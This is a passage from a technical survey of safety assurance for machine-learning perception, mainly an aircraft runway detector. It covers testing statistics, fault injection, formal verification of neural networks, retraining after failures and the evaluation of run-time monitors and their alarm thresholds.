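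Limits on use also affect the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* removed training images from outside the ODD so that the network would learn only from expected conditions. This keeps the data consistent with the specification but ties them to one version of the limits. Between 2024 and 2026, the permitted descent angle for the runway task widened from 2.2–3.8 degrees to 1.8–5.2 degrees, and the permitted yaw at long range grew from 10 to 24 degrees on either side. A dataset built strictly for the earlier limits has no descent steeper than 3.8 degrees, so a team that adopts the later limits has to generate new images and retrain the network.

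## Finding faults before use by testing and verification

Better data and narrower limits still leave faults in a trained network, and its developers do not know which ones. They can look for them by running the system in chosen conditions, searching for conditions that make it fail, inserting faults on purpose, or proving properties mathematically. What a pass establishes depends on the method:

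| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario test | Chosen conditions and a limit on the result | Pass or fail for each scenario | The system stayed within the limit in those scenarios |
| Search in simulation | Ranges of conditions and a score for danger | The worst conditions found | The search found no failure in the time it had |
| Random trials | Conditions drawn as they occur in service | A number of failures | An upper bound on the failure probability |
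| Fault injection | An artificial fault | The system's response | The system tolerates that fault in those conditions |
| Formal verification | A network and a property | A proof, a counterexample or no answer | The property holds for every input it covers |

### Scenario tests and searches

A scenario test of the landing system fixes the airport, the lighting and the flight path. The team runs the approach in a simulator and checks whether the difference between the computed and true positions stays within a preset limit. A pass applies only to that scenario, that version of the network and that simulator. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* states that engineers who generate test data virtually have to validate the whole generation process and check it against real data.

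Experts can only write scenarios they think of. In an automatic search, they instead give an algorithm the permitted range of each condition and a score for danger, such as the largest position error that lasts more than a second. The algorithm might run 100 approaches, keep the ten with the highest danger scores, vary them slightly and repeat. It could then find a combination nobody had suggested, such as a low sun over two close runways. A search by Fremont and colleagues found conditions in which Boeing's experimental taxiing system left the runway.

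If the algorithm has access to the network's weights, it can also use gradients to search for the most damaging change to each pixel, as adversarial training does. This search needs far fewer attempts, but it may produce images that no camera would capture.

A search does not measure how often the system fails in service. If 40 of 1,000 runs fail, that does not mean the failure rate in service is 4 per cent, because the algorithm favours runs that are likely to fail. For the same reason, a search that finds no failures gives no bound on the failure rate.

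Some teams use coverage to measure how thoroughly they have tested. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes methods that generate test inputs until they meet a coverage target, such as activating a given share of the network's neurons. The idea comes from ordinary software, where a line of code that no test has run may hide a defect. Coverage is much less convincing for a network, because the same neurons can produce both correct and wrong boxes. For example, a test set could activate every neuron in the runway detector without including any parallel runways.

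### What failure-free testing can show

Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The probability of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

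p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 approaches without a failure, the team can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the landing system fails on at most 1 approach in 100. To claim at most 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, it needs about 300,000 approaches without a failure. At 80 seconds per approach, one simulator running in real time would need about nine months. A fleet of 100 aircraft making four landings a day each would need about two years. If one approach fails, the team needs about 474,000 approaches in total.

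Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile is a trial, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a car is no worse takes

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent confidence for components, which would reduce the distance to about 64 million miles.

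These figures are the best case, because they assume that nobody dies during the test. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20 per cent, the developers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and some 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are common enough to test for, since at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without one would be enough. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles without a death by 2015, which is only enough to bound their death rate at about 230 per 100 million miles, some 200 times the human rate.

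The bound also depends on several assumptions, and learned components put all of them under strain.

The trials have to be independent, and frames from one approach tend to be right or wrong together, so the team should count each approach as one trial. If the detector gets every frame right in 375 approaches, the evidence supports an error rate of at most 1 in 125 approaches. A camera that takes ten frames a second records 800 frames per approach, or 300,000 in total, and treating each frame as a trial would wrongly lower the bound to 1 in 100,000 frames.

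The tests also have to resemble actual use. If only 15 of 300 test approaches involve parallel runways, the true failure rate at airports with such runways could be as high as 18 per cent, even if none of the 300 fails. An airline that flies mostly to those airports would learn very little from the overall bound of 1 per cent.

The system must not change during the test because, strictly speaking, retraining resets the count of test miles to zero. A developer who retrains every month will never drive 275 million miles with one version.

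Finally, the team has to detect each failure, because an undetected one would count as a success. A simulator provides the aircraft's true position, but on a real approach the team needs an independent and more accurate measurement.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how BMW developed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. It calls reliance on field testing alone the "approval trap" and proposes testing components separately, then calculating the failure rate of the whole. In its example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors missed 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively, which gives estimated failure probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, and about 1.1 in 100,000 for the combination. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters.

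This saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If heavy rain made two of them miss the same pedestrian in 1 of 10,000 encounters, the car would fail about ten times as often as calculated. Nine out of ten tests of 1,000 encounters would include no such case. The calculation is still worth doing, but the team also needs evidence of independence, which the 1,000 encounters can't provide.

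### Inserting faults on purpose

Fault injection means putting an artificial fault or error into a system to see how it responds. It is especially useful for testing the parts meant to catch errors. In the earlier example, the detector boxed the wrong runway on 1 approach in 1,000, and the run-time check had to catch 99 per cent of these errors. By the 3/n rule, the check must catch about 300 errors without a miss to support that 99 per cent figure. The detector would take about 300,000 approaches to make that many errors, which is as many as testing the whole system would take. If the team inserts wrong boxes instead, it can finish the test in a working day.

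The resulting bound applies only to the kind of error inserted. If the artificial boxes are half a kilometre off and the real wrong boxes lie on a runway 250 metres away, the check could catch all 300 artificial boxes and still miss the real ones.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* reports an experiment on a neural network that estimates how much charge is left in a car battery. An estimate that is too low can lead to overcharging and, in the worst case, uncontrolled overheating. The researchers, from the Swedish institute RISE, paired the network with a conventional monitor that reads voltage and temperature and can block an unsafe estimate. They assessed the monitor under ISO 26262 and the network under ISO/PAS 8800. They then assigned each sensor safety measure in ISO 26262 to either the monitor or the network. The measures assigned to the network covered detecting abnormal behaviour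 during operation, comparing its output with expected results in tests, and handling out-of-range inputs.

The experiment compared actual with expected results, using an existing network that estimates the charge from 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature. The computer stores each reading as a 64-bit number, in which the first bit gives the sign, the next 11 set the scale and the rest hold the digits. The researchers fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle and compared the estimates with those from undamaged data. They tested both values for each of bits 3 to 64 in all three inputs, a total of 372 combinations.

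| Input | Effect on the charge estimate | Where a bit fixed at 1 had the most effect |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | Largest | Bit 11, below about 44% charge |
| Current | Medium | Bit 12, above about 73% charge |
| Temperature | Smallest | Bit 12, below about 33% charge |

Faults in the scale bits did the most damage, and the effect of faults in the digits fell steeply from the most to the least significant. Fixing a bit at 1 changes nothing if it is already 1, so some faults had no effect for part of the cycle. The software rescales every input to between 0 and 1, and bit 11 is already 1 while the voltage is in the upper half of that range. Once the voltage falls into the lower half, the same fault can turn 0.4 into 1.6, so a test that stopped at half charge would have missed it.

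A simple range check would reject 1.6, but fixing bit 11 at 0 turns 0.8 into 0.2, which looks like a normal reading. The developers also could not have ranked the faults by their effect from the inputs alone. Temperature readings changed most when the researchers fixed bits at 0, yet the estimates changed least.

The experiment has several gaps as safety evidence. The researchers measured the size of each deviation but not its direction, although underestimates are the dangerous ones. They used only discharge cycles, but overcharging happens during charging, and they set no pass/fail limit. They also left testing the monitor to future work. That test matters because the monitor also reads the voltage, and a fault in the voltage signal caused the network's largest errors. If both use the same sensor, one fault could cause errors in both.

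A fixed bit imitates a damaged sensor or circuit, and the RISE researchers report that studies of AI systems often use this kind of fault. Real failures are more varied. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, reviewed 160 papers and code repositories and compared the faults that cause failures with those that researchers inject. For the part of an AI system that users deal with directly, the lists overlap only in part:

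| Source of failure | Examples of what goes wrong | What researchers inject |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Wrong format, noise, conditions that drift over time | Noise, missing values, outliers, sudden or gradual drift |
| Development | Coding mistakes, wrong algorithm, misuse of another service | Faults in calls to other services |
| Deployment | Outdated model, wrong file path, too little computing power | No separate category |
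| Network | Delayed or lost data | Transmission faults |
| Attack | Inputs designed to deceive the model | Simulated attacks |

Yu and colleagues conclude that builders of injection tools take too little account of what is known about real failures. The deployment row supports this conclusion. Loading last year's network into the landing system is a fault that would be easy to imitate and could do far more harm than a little image noise. Even in the data row, the injected faults match real ones only by type. Random noise added to a runway image counts as "noise", but it may have little in common with rain on a camera lens.

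### Proving that small changes do no harm

Formal verification tries to settle by mathematics what would happen for every input in a set. The most common property is local robustness. For an image x, a network f and a limit ε, it requires that

label f(x′) = label f(x) for every x′ with max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

A verifier checks whether changing each pixel value by at most ε can change the network's answer. It either proves that this is impossible, finds a counterexample (an altered image that does change the answer), or runs out of time.

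The leading tools push ranges of values through the network instead of single values. Suppose that an input x lies between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, another does the same for −x, and the network adds the two outputs. The true result never exceeds 1. But each neuron can output up to 1, so adding their ranges gives an upper bound of 2, which is too loose to prove that the result stays below 1.5. If the tool splits the input range at 0, one neuron outputs 0 in each half, so the bound drops to 1 and the proof succeeds. Large networks may need an enormous number of splits.

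Huang and colleagues wrote in 2018 that verification worked only on small networks or with approximations. The largest network in the annual competition for verification tools now has 138 million parameters. In 2025 it was in an extended track, for problems that fewer than half of the teams had voted to include in the main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). By 2026 it was in the main track, where the winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

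The number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty, however. Some problems for the largest network allow a change to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. Results for four image classifiers trained to be robust show that the best tool can fail on much smaller networks. The first three classifiers work on images only 32 pixels wide.

| Images and permitted change | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and proven robust | No answer within 1,000 seconds |
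|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 of 255 brightness steps | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Finding failures is easier than proving their absence. The competition included a deliberately basic tool that runs a gradient-based search and then attempts a simple proof. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 per cent as many proofs. Developers with little time will therefore find most of the failures that can be found by running a search, but a search that finds nothing does not prove that there are no failures. For example, one set of competition problems contains counterexamples that its makers hid from this kind of search.

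Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. Many verifiers base their proofs on exact arithmetic, whereas a computer rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues warn that rounding can change the verdict for inputs very close to the boundary, so a proof may not fully hold on the aircraft's computer.

Formal methods can be used to check whether small networks with a few physical inputs meet their safety requirements, although *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* describes these methods as unusable for most AI models. One long-standing set of problems concerns networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs describing the aircraft, so a single property can cover a range of flight situations. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition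 allowed 116 seconds for each proof.

The objection is much stronger for images, because robustness covers only a small part of what could go wrong. A proof for one runway image covers only tiny changes to that image, not images from other landing approaches. If the detector has boxed the wrong runway, the proof shows only that it will keep doing so under those tiny changes. The competition's object-detection problem uses a cut-down network and images 52 pixels wide. It requires at least one sufficiently confident box to keep predicting the same object. A similar property for runways would also have to specify where the box must lie, because otherwise a box around the parallel runway could satisfy it.

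Researchers have tried to state properties in terms of movement instead of pixels. One set of competition problems covers camera shifts, but only of about a hundredth of a millimetre, while an aircraft moves tens of metres between decisions. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) identifies the underlying difficulty for landing systems, which is that a verifier needs a mathematical model of how the aircraft's position determines the image. It adds such a model to the network so that existing tools can check the whole loop. In a competition problem on taxiing aircraft, a second network generates the image from the aircraft's position and heading. These proofs relate more closely to the hazard because they cover a range of positions. But they hold only for images that the model or generator can produce, which may not include those of a real runway with puddles and tyre marks.

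### Repairing what a test has found

When a test fails, engineers usually add similar images and retrain the model. This may make the test pass without removing the fault. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* recommends looking for the root cause in the safety requirements, the data and the design of the model. If the detector marks the wrong runway at one airport, the data may lack images of parallel runways. But it is also possible that the requirements do not specify which runway to detect, or that the design gives the vision system no access to the crew's runway selection. More images of that airport would not fix the requirements or the design, though the detector might learn to favour the correct runway there.

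The evidence on retraining from discovered failures is limited and mixed. In the taxiing study by Fremont and colleagues, retraining removed several kinds of failure, but others remained. The competition's image classifiers offer a larger but less direct test, because their developers trained them to withstand small changes. For the first CIFAR-10 network, the share of test images classified correctly is 17.5 percentage points higher than the share proven robust, and unanswered cases account for at most 6.6 of those points. At least 10.9 per cent of the test images therefore still have a counterexample of the kind the training was meant to eliminate.

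Repeated repair also weakens the statistical evidence. A detector that fails on 1 approach in 100 has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 trials. If a team tests 14 retrained versions that are no better than this, the chance that at least one passes is about even. If one did, the team would release a version that passed by luck and quote a bound on its failure rate that no longer holds.

A sounder procedure is to state the suspected cause, retrain, and test on new cases that share that cause but differ in their details. If the model failed in low sun at one airport, the new cases would be low-sun approaches at airports that were not in the training set or the earlier tests. The team also has to repeat the tests that the old version passed, because retraining can damage behaviour that was correct.

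Even then, some errors will remain. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticises ISO 26262 for expecting developers to resolve every error they identify, which it considers unsuitable for perception. Its example is a requirement to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. Every current system will violate this requirement somewhere if tested enough. This is a good reason to estimate the remaining error rate, but not to ignore individual failures. Ten misses at the same airport, for example, probably have a common cause that someone can find, while ten misses spread over ten airports may be part of the remaining error rate.

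## Detecting errors at run time

Testing leaves some errors in place, so designers often add a run-time monitor to reject outputs that look unsafe. The landing aircraft has no independent source for the correct bounding box in each image, so the monitor has to rely on indirect signs, such as unusual flight conditions, an unusual image or unusual values inside the network.

Safety engineers are used to more direct checks. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mobile robot that must not hit people. Its monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. A car that should stop for pedestrians but only slow down for other vehicles is harder to monitor, because a simple laser signal does not distinguish between them. That information has to come from the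 learned component, which is the component the monitor is supposed to check.

### Conditions, familiarity and correctness

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* sorts monitors by what they check. One type checks whether the system is within its operational design domain (ODD). An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for signs that the network is getting the input wrong, which can happen even when the input resembles the training data.

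These properties can come apart, as some invented landing images show:

| Image | Within the ODD | Like the training data | Detector correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ordinary airport | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear day, red desert soil that no training image shows | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clear day, ordinary airport, box cuts off a corner | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clear day, ordinary airport, approach too steep | No | Yes | Yes |

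Only the last column depends on the particular network. After retraining, the detector may get the third image right and another one wrong, so an OMS monitor built for the old network may not fit the new one.

Many researchers use "OOD detection" more loosely, for any method that flags unusual activity, including activity inside the network. In the runway study, methods that read internal values or outputs count as OMS monitors. An unusual internal value could come from an unusual image or from the network mishandling an ordinary one, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two cases.

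### One algorithm of each kind

The simplest ODD monitor is a set of range checks. The runway detector's monitor reads the aircraft's position and attitude from other sensors, such as satellite navigation and inertial units, and compares six numbers with fixed limits. If the aircraft is 4,000 metres from the threshold and 300 metres above it, its descent angle is arctan(300/4,000), or about 4.3 degrees. This exceeds the experiment's limit of 3.8 degrees, so the monitor rejects the image before it reaches the detector. Engineers can read and verify such rules, but the monitor can enforce limits only on quantities that are measured. The runway images came without weather data, so the monitor could not check the weather.

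The OOD monitor summarises each image in four numbers: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. The developers compute these for every training image and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to each property. They set an accepted range for each property by cutting off the extremes, for example the outermost 1 per cent. During a landing, the monitor rejects an image if any property is outside its range. Fog raises brightness and removes edges, so the monitor will probably detect it. A strange combination of ordinary values will pass because the monitor checks each property separately.

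The OMS monitor draws boxes around internal values (these have nothing to do with the bounding boxes in the image). It works in four steps:

1. Run the trained detector on its training images and record, for each detection, the values in the last layer before the output.
2. Keep only the values that belong to correct detections.
3. Sort them into groups of similar values and find the smallest box that encloses each group.
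4. In operation, reject a detection whose values lie outside every box.

Suppose each detection has only two internal values, and three correct detections give (2, 5), (3, 6) and (4, 5). The smallest box containing them runs from 2 to 4 in the first value and from 5 to 6 in the second. A new detection at (3.5, 5.2) falls inside the box and passes, while one at (6, 1) does not. Correct detections are grouped, with a box for each group, because one large box around them all would enclose a lot of empty space, and errors in that space would pass.

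None of these monitors is likely to catch the most dangerous error in the running example, a high-confidence box around the parallel runway. The aircraft is within its limits, the image has ordinary brightness and edges, and the detector has found a real runway, so its internal values should look like those of correct detections.

### Checking outputs against written rules

Some errors break a rule that an engineer can write down. A runway 45 metres wide should be about 13 pixels wide in the image from 3,000 metres away, so a box 40 pixels wide must be wrong. A box around a parallel runway of the same width would satisfy that rule, but it would appear about 74 pixels to one side if that runway lay 250 metres from the selected one and the aircraft was lined up correctly. A rule about sideways position could catch this error, provided the monitor receives the crew's selection and an independent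 estimate of the aircraft's position.

Rules can also cover behaviour over time. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, write them in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured quantities may change. One of their templates is

G(C → F_[0,Δt] R)

where G means "always" and F means "at some point within the stated interval". Whenever condition C holds, R must hold within Δt seconds. For the runway detector, C could be that the aircraft is less than 3,000 metres out, and R that the detector reports a box with confidence above 0.7. Software then turns the formula into a small monitoring program.

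Yang and Wang tested their framework, FAME, on a pedestrian detector in the driving simulator CARLA. They required the detector to report any object it classifies as a pedestrian within 30 metres with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector failed in 31 of the difficult runs, and FAME's monitor caught 29 of these failures, or 93.5 per cent. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs and used less than 0.1 per cent as much computing time as the detector.

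With only 31 failures, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 79 to 99 per cent. Yang and Wang calculate that zero false alarms in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6 per cent. They give no false-alarm count for the 69 difficult runs in which the detector did not fail, although these are where one would expect false alarms.

A bigger problem is that Yang and Wang logged a failure when the detector's output broke the same rule that the monitor checked. A high detection rate therefore shows mainly that the monitor implements its formula. It gives little information about how many dangerous errors the formula covers.

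In both misses, the detector confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the rule did not cover objects in other classes. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that a true pedestrian must never receive the label "statue". A monitor in a moving car could not apply this rule, because doing so requires knowing which objects are truly pedestrians. The same problem arises when the detector fails to report a pedestrian. Yang and Wang acknowledge that their method is limited by the quality of its specifications.

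### Counting gains and costs

A monitor that rejects everything catches every error and makes the system useless. The runway researchers therefore use three measures together. For n outputs:

safety gain = (wrong outputs rejected) / n

residual hazard = (wrong outputs accepted) / n

availability cost = (right outputs rejected) / n

The safety gain and the residual hazard always add up to the error rate without a monitor.

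Suppose that a detector produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. A monitor rejects half of the wrong ones and 30 per cent of the right ones:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Right | 2,940 | 6,860 | 9,800 |
| Total | 3,040 | 6,960 | 10,000 |

The safety gain is 0.01, the residual hazard is 0.01 and the availability cost is 0.294. The monitor halves the number of errors that reach the next stage, but it still lets 100 through and discards 2,940 good outputs. Only about 1 alarm in 30 is justified, so a crew that saw every alarm would soon stop trusting them.

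Much of the gain comes from using the detector less. Rejecting 3,040 outputs at random would remove about 61 errors on average, so the monitor's skill accounts for only the other 39. The error rate among accepted outputs falls from 2 per cent to 1.4 per cent. This rate is worth reporting alongside the three measures because random rejection does not improve it.

Like a plain error rate, these measures ignore how serious an error is and how long it lasts.

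### The runway experiment

The most useful test for the running example is in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, which puts the three simple monitors in series. The ODD monitor and then the OOD monitor run before the detector, and the OMS monitor runs after it.

The images came from LARD, an earlier version of the dataset used in the eleven-detector comparison, and were generated with Google Earth Studio. The researchers kept only the 7,868 of 12,212 training images that lay within the approach cone, using 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five others for validation. They trained YOLOv5-n, a small detector that can run in real time, for 20 passes through the data. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, including some images from outside the approach cone.

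The detector was counted as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or drew a false box. A box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70 per cent of the total area the two covered. By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images.

The paper describes the safety gain as a proportion of dangerous images and the availability cost as a proportion of safe ones, but its formulas divide both by the total number of images. The last three columns below show the published values converted into shares that are easier to interpret.

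| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong images rejected | Right images rejected | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% | 19.5% |
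| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
| OOD and OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 25% | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The paper reports that the combined monitors rejected about half of the errors and reduced availability by about 0.3. The loss of good service was greater than 0.3, because the system lost 39 per cent of its correct images. Of the images that passed, 17.7 per cent were wrong, only slightly less than the 20.2 per cent before monitoring.

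The ODD and OOD monitors did little better than chance on these images, since each rejected images the detector got right and images it got wrong at almost the same rate. Only the OMS monitor distinguished the two much better than chance. Combining it with the ODD monitor gave about the same error rate among accepted images as using all three, and rejected far fewer images that the detector got right. The ODD monitor's main purpose, however, is to keep the system within the conditions for which the developers have evidence, even if the detector happens to work outside them.

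The researchers conclude that the three kinds of monitor complement one another, because the combined gain (0.097) nearly matches the sum of the separate gains (0.127). Three independent filters with the same rejection rates would gain about 0.102, so the monitors overlap slightly more than they would by chance. Combining them is still useful, but a design in which each monitor catches what the others miss would gain more.

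Some of the error figures are slightly inconsistent. Every test image contains one runway, and the detector found 78.1 per cent of them, so the error rate should be at least 21.9 per cent, not the reported 20.2 per cent. This small gap may come from different settings. The published precision and recall also imply that the detector drew no box in at least 10 per cent of the images, about half of the errors. These errors are probably less dangerous than the rest because a missing box is easy to notice.

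### Fog, blur and noise

The researchers then altered the test images with five kinds of corruption (brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise), each at three strengths, to make 15 new versions of the test set. The ODD monitor could not detect these changes because the aircraft's position and attitude stayed the same. The table shows the results for six of the 15 versions, again converted into shares of the wrong and right images.

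| Corruption | Images wrong without a monitor | OOD: wrong rejected | OOD: right rejected | OMS: wrong rejected | OMS: right rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight brightening | 28% | 85% | 80% | 23% | 12% |
| Slight fog | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Strong fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 100% | 22% | 20% |
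| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

When the OOD monitor recognised a corruption, it rejected nearly every image, including those the detector still got right (71 per cent in strong fog). This is reasonable for a system whose ODD excludes bad weather, and it partly makes up for the ODD monitor's lack of weather data. The researchers accept the loss of correct results because they expect such corruption to be rare. The OOD monitor was much less useful against medium-strength frosted blur, where it missed most errors and rejected correct results more often than wrong ones.

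The OMS monitor did badly in strong noise. It rejected 46 per cent of the images that the detector got right and only 6 per cent of those the detector got wrong. A likely reason is that the detector drew no boxes in most of the noisy images, which left the monitor no detections to inspect. If so, a simple rule that raises an alarm whenever the detector draws no box would have caught many of these errors.

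The researchers judge that availability with these monitors is still too low for safety-critical use. They chose simple methods to illustrate the three categories, so more advanced monitors may do much better. The tests also treat each image separately. Losing 39 per cent of the correct frames might be tolerable if the losses were scattered over an 80-second approach, but could make the system unusable if they came in one block.

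### When familiar inputs go wrong

For years, researchers mostly judged monitors by how well they recognised unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that this can give a false impression of safety. A network can be wrong on inputs like those in its training set, and a perfect out-of-distribution monitor would accept those errors. It would also reject unfamiliar inputs that the network handles well.

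There is also no clear boundary between familiar and "unfamiliar" inputs. In one of their examples, a network classified 93.7 per cent of small photographs correctly. When the researchers brightened the images in three steps, accuracy fell to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 per cent. Someone has to decide at which step the images become out-of-distribution, and a monitor's score depends on that decision. It is much clearer whether the network classified a given photograph correctly.

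Guérin and colleagues tested the argument with three image datasets and two network designs. For each dataset they prepared nine sets of unfamiliar images:

- three with new kinds of object
- three with brightness changes, blur or coarse pixels
- three with deliberate attacks

This gave 54 combinations. They then simulated a perfect OOD monitor, using their knowledge of which images were unfamiliar. Even in the easiest case, with new kinds of object, the monitor caught a median of less than 93 per cent of errors. For altered and attacked images, it caught a smaller share and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

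The shares of errors caught depend heavily on how many unfamiliar images a test contains, and they could be much lower in service. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs show new kinds of object, and that the network gets all of these wrong, along with 7 per cent of the other 9,900. There are then 793 errors, and a perfect OOD monitor catches only the 100 on new objects, or 13 per cent.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. The ranking changed when they scored the monitors on catching errors instead of recognising unfamiliar images, so a developer who chose by the usual score could pick the wrong one. Part of their remedy is to build the monitor without the training images that the network itself gets wrong. For one network, this meant removing 127 of 50,000 images. Across all 54 combinations, the share of errors that a box monitor caught rose from 75 to 77 per cent on average,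 with almost no change in precision. The gain is small but takes little extra work, and the runway experiment used the same method.

Later work has largely accepted the criticism without abandoning OOD monitors. Ferreira and colleagues repeat that developers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches. They add that its performance can vary between threats, so tests have to include each threat that the safety analysis identifies. Three of the researchers behind the original criticism also worked on the runway experiment, which uses OOD monitors for the narrower task of rejecting clearly unusual images before the detector runs. The noise results support rejecting such images first, because the OMS monitor was least reliable on the most distorted images.

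Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) show in *Monitizer* that a monitor can work well on one kind of unfamiliar input and fail on another. They scored monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar image a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. On a network that reads handwritten digits, a monitor called GradNorm scored 0.89 for images with added noise, the best of the 19 they scored. For images with inverted colours it scored 0, meaning it ranked every inverted image as more familiar than every normal one. Another monitor, based on statistical distance from the training data, scored 0.66 for the noisy images and 1.00 for the inverted ones.

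### Setting the threshold

Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it triggers an alarm. AUROC does not require this choice because it averages performance over all thresholds, but a landing aid needs a specific threshold.

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes an early monitor that stores which neurons in a late layer were on or off for each correctly classified training image. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm if a new image's pattern differs from every stored pattern in more than a chosen number of neurons. Cheng and colleagues tested it on a network that reads handwritten digits and misclassifies 1.19 per cent of validation images. The last two columns below are calculated from their published rates.

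| Differences allowed | Images that trigger an alarm | Alarms that are real errors | Errors caught | Right images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% | 0.4% |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise that, with two differences allowed, the monitor raises no alarm on 99.4 per cent of images and nearly a third of its alarms are justified. However, it also misses 84 per cent of the errors. Whether this is a good setting depends on how harmful an error is compared with a lost output, which the safety analysis has to determine.

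Choosing a threshold from data requires examples of errors, ideally of the kind the system will meet. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested what happens when developers do not know what that will be. They used 24 monitors and nine threats, such as blur, new kinds of object and attacks. They chose each threshold on one of four sets of images and then tested the monitor on ordinary images mixed with a single threat:

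| Images used to choose the threshold | What the developers are assumed to know |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | Nothing about threats |
| Ordinary images and the threat in the test | The threat that will occur |
| Ordinary images and the eight other threats | Threats in general, but not this one |
| Ordinary images and all nine threats | The right threat among many others |

The threshold worked best when developers knew the threat. Adding the eight other threats did not make up for not knowing it, and made the threshold worse when developers did know it. A set with many threats contains both strange images that the network gets right and nearly normal ones that it gets wrong, so the scores for right and wrong outputs spread out and overlap.

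For developers who do not know the threat, Dang and colleagues recommend using ordinary images only and choosing the threshold that maximises

√(share of wrong outputs rejected × share of right outputs accepted)

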